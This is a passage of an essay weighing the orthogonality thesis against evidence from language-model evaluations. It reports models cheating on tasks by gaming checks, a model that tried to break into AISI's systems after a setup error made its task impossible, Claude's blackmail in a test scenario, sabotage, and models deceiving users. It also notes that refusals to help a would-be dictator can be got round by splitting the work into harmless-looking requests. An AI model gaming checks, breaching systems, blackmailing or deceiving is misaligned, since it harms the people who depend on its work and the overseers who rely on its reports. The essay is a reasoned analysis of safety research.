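Gray Swan's ranking is only weak evidence for moral optimism. Some of the most capable models cheated least, but the companies that built them may also have worked hardest to train cheating out of them, and a ranking of finished products cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of training. Kutasov and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because it changed the training and started from the same model. Gray Swan itself blames training for much of the problem. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company's explanation, which is that when passing a check earns the reward, models may learn to get past the check and skip the work itself.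 This is the same problem the CoastRunners boat showed, now in a system that can also write software.

Requests for political help produce a similar spread. In *AI #163*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports the results of Andy Hall's test of whether models refuse to help a government seize dictatorial power. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored 84%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 59%, Grok 23% and DeepSeek 8%. Mowshowitz adds that a would-be dictator could get round most refusals by splitting the work into requests that look harmless. A high score therefore shows that a model refuses obvious requests, which is useful, but it is not evidence that the model has a settled aim to protect democracy.

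The cheating rates also don't measure final goals. Mantas Mazeika, who also worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. We would not expect a few words in a prompt to remove a goal that a machine pursued for its own sake. Some models may also have misunderstood the rules. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time, and often described forbidden actions as allowed.

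Misunderstanding does not explain every case, however. AISI found cases in which a model's written reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action. In the most striking run, a setup error had made the task impossible. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service, and used it to try to get into AISI's systems.

None of these systems perfectly illustrates the orthogonality thesis. The boat has a clear and silly goal but can do only one thing. The language models can do many things, but nobody knows for certain what their final goals are. Still, the language models show that one system can combine broad competence, moral knowledge and bad conduct. That rules out the simplest version of the optimists' view, in which a machine that understands what it is doing will not do wrong.

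### Human text and human values

Language models have nevertheless turned out far more humane than the paperclip maximizer, and some writers think this weakens the orthogonality thesis. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* makes the fullest case. It argues that a model has to learn certain norms to predict human writing, such as that a promise binds the speaker, that an accusation calls for an answer and that an excuse admits a fault. Learning these norms cannot be cleanly separated from learning what words mean, so a system whose competence depends on using them may be unable to remain indifferent to them. On this view, later training selects from values the model already has.

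The essay also points out that models fail as overworked employees do, by bluffing, flattering, cutting corners and hiding mistakes, and show little sign of a coherent alien purpose. It cites a 2026 study of strategic games in which models trained only on text prediction were better at forecasting people's choices than models with further training, by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. This held only in games with several rounds, where people return favours and retaliate.

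Much of this is evidence of knowledge. A con artist has to understand promises and excuses at least as well as an honest person does, and predicting that people will return a favour is different from wanting to return one. The essay acknowledges that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not necessarily a saint. It replies that later training works because the model can already play many characters. But those characters include villains, which may be why training on insecure code was enough to make a model act like one. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude's blackmail had the same source. They think the model took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. In a related test of sabotage, it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

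In an essay, Cosmos Institute accepts that the orthogonality thesis is correct in its most abstract form but disputes its use as a guide to the systems companies are building. This is a good argument about likelihood, because a method that starts from human writing should produce human-like values more often than one that starts from an arbitrary reward. But Cosmos Institute goes too far in claiming that there should have been more catastrophes by now if orthogonality applied strongly to language models, because the thesis is not about how often anything happens.

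Dalrymple's change of mind has the same limits. In *Dialogue*, he says that recent models have grasped what it is to be good, instead of merely mirroring human opinion, but he still thinks that strategic and moral capabilities can be separated. He now believes the most efficient route to strategic ability involves learning nearly every human concept and making those concepts more coherent, which makes it much easier to get a system to act well. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he considers it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

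His claim about efficiency could matter to strong orthogonality, but it concerns how systems learn concepts, and a paperclip maximizer could learn the concept of goodness in the same way and use it only to predict people. Alfour doubts that the models have learned even that much. He finds that they contradict themselves on moral questions, give answers that depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and regularly try to deceive him. Dalrymple agrees that models often deceive their users, and blames this partly on the hostile instructions that companies give them. He also says that his confidence returned largely through talking to the models about goodness, and that this ought to make some people suspicious. That suspicion is reasonable, because a system trained to give answers people approve of would be persuasive on this subject whether or not it cared about being good.

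How long the optimistic argument holds depends on how developers train their systems. Kutasov and colleagues report that laboratories are rapidly expanding reinforcement learning based on results, and warn that the usual safety training may not keep up. The more of its ability a model gains from being rewarded for passing checks, rather than from human text, the less reason there is to expect it to share the values of the people who wrote that text. The Cosmos essay suggests testing whether developers could align an agent that had learned from no human language, demonstrations or feedback as easily as they align a language model. If they could, then human text contributes little to alignment. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it can only play board games, which give it too few ways to behave badly to settle the question.
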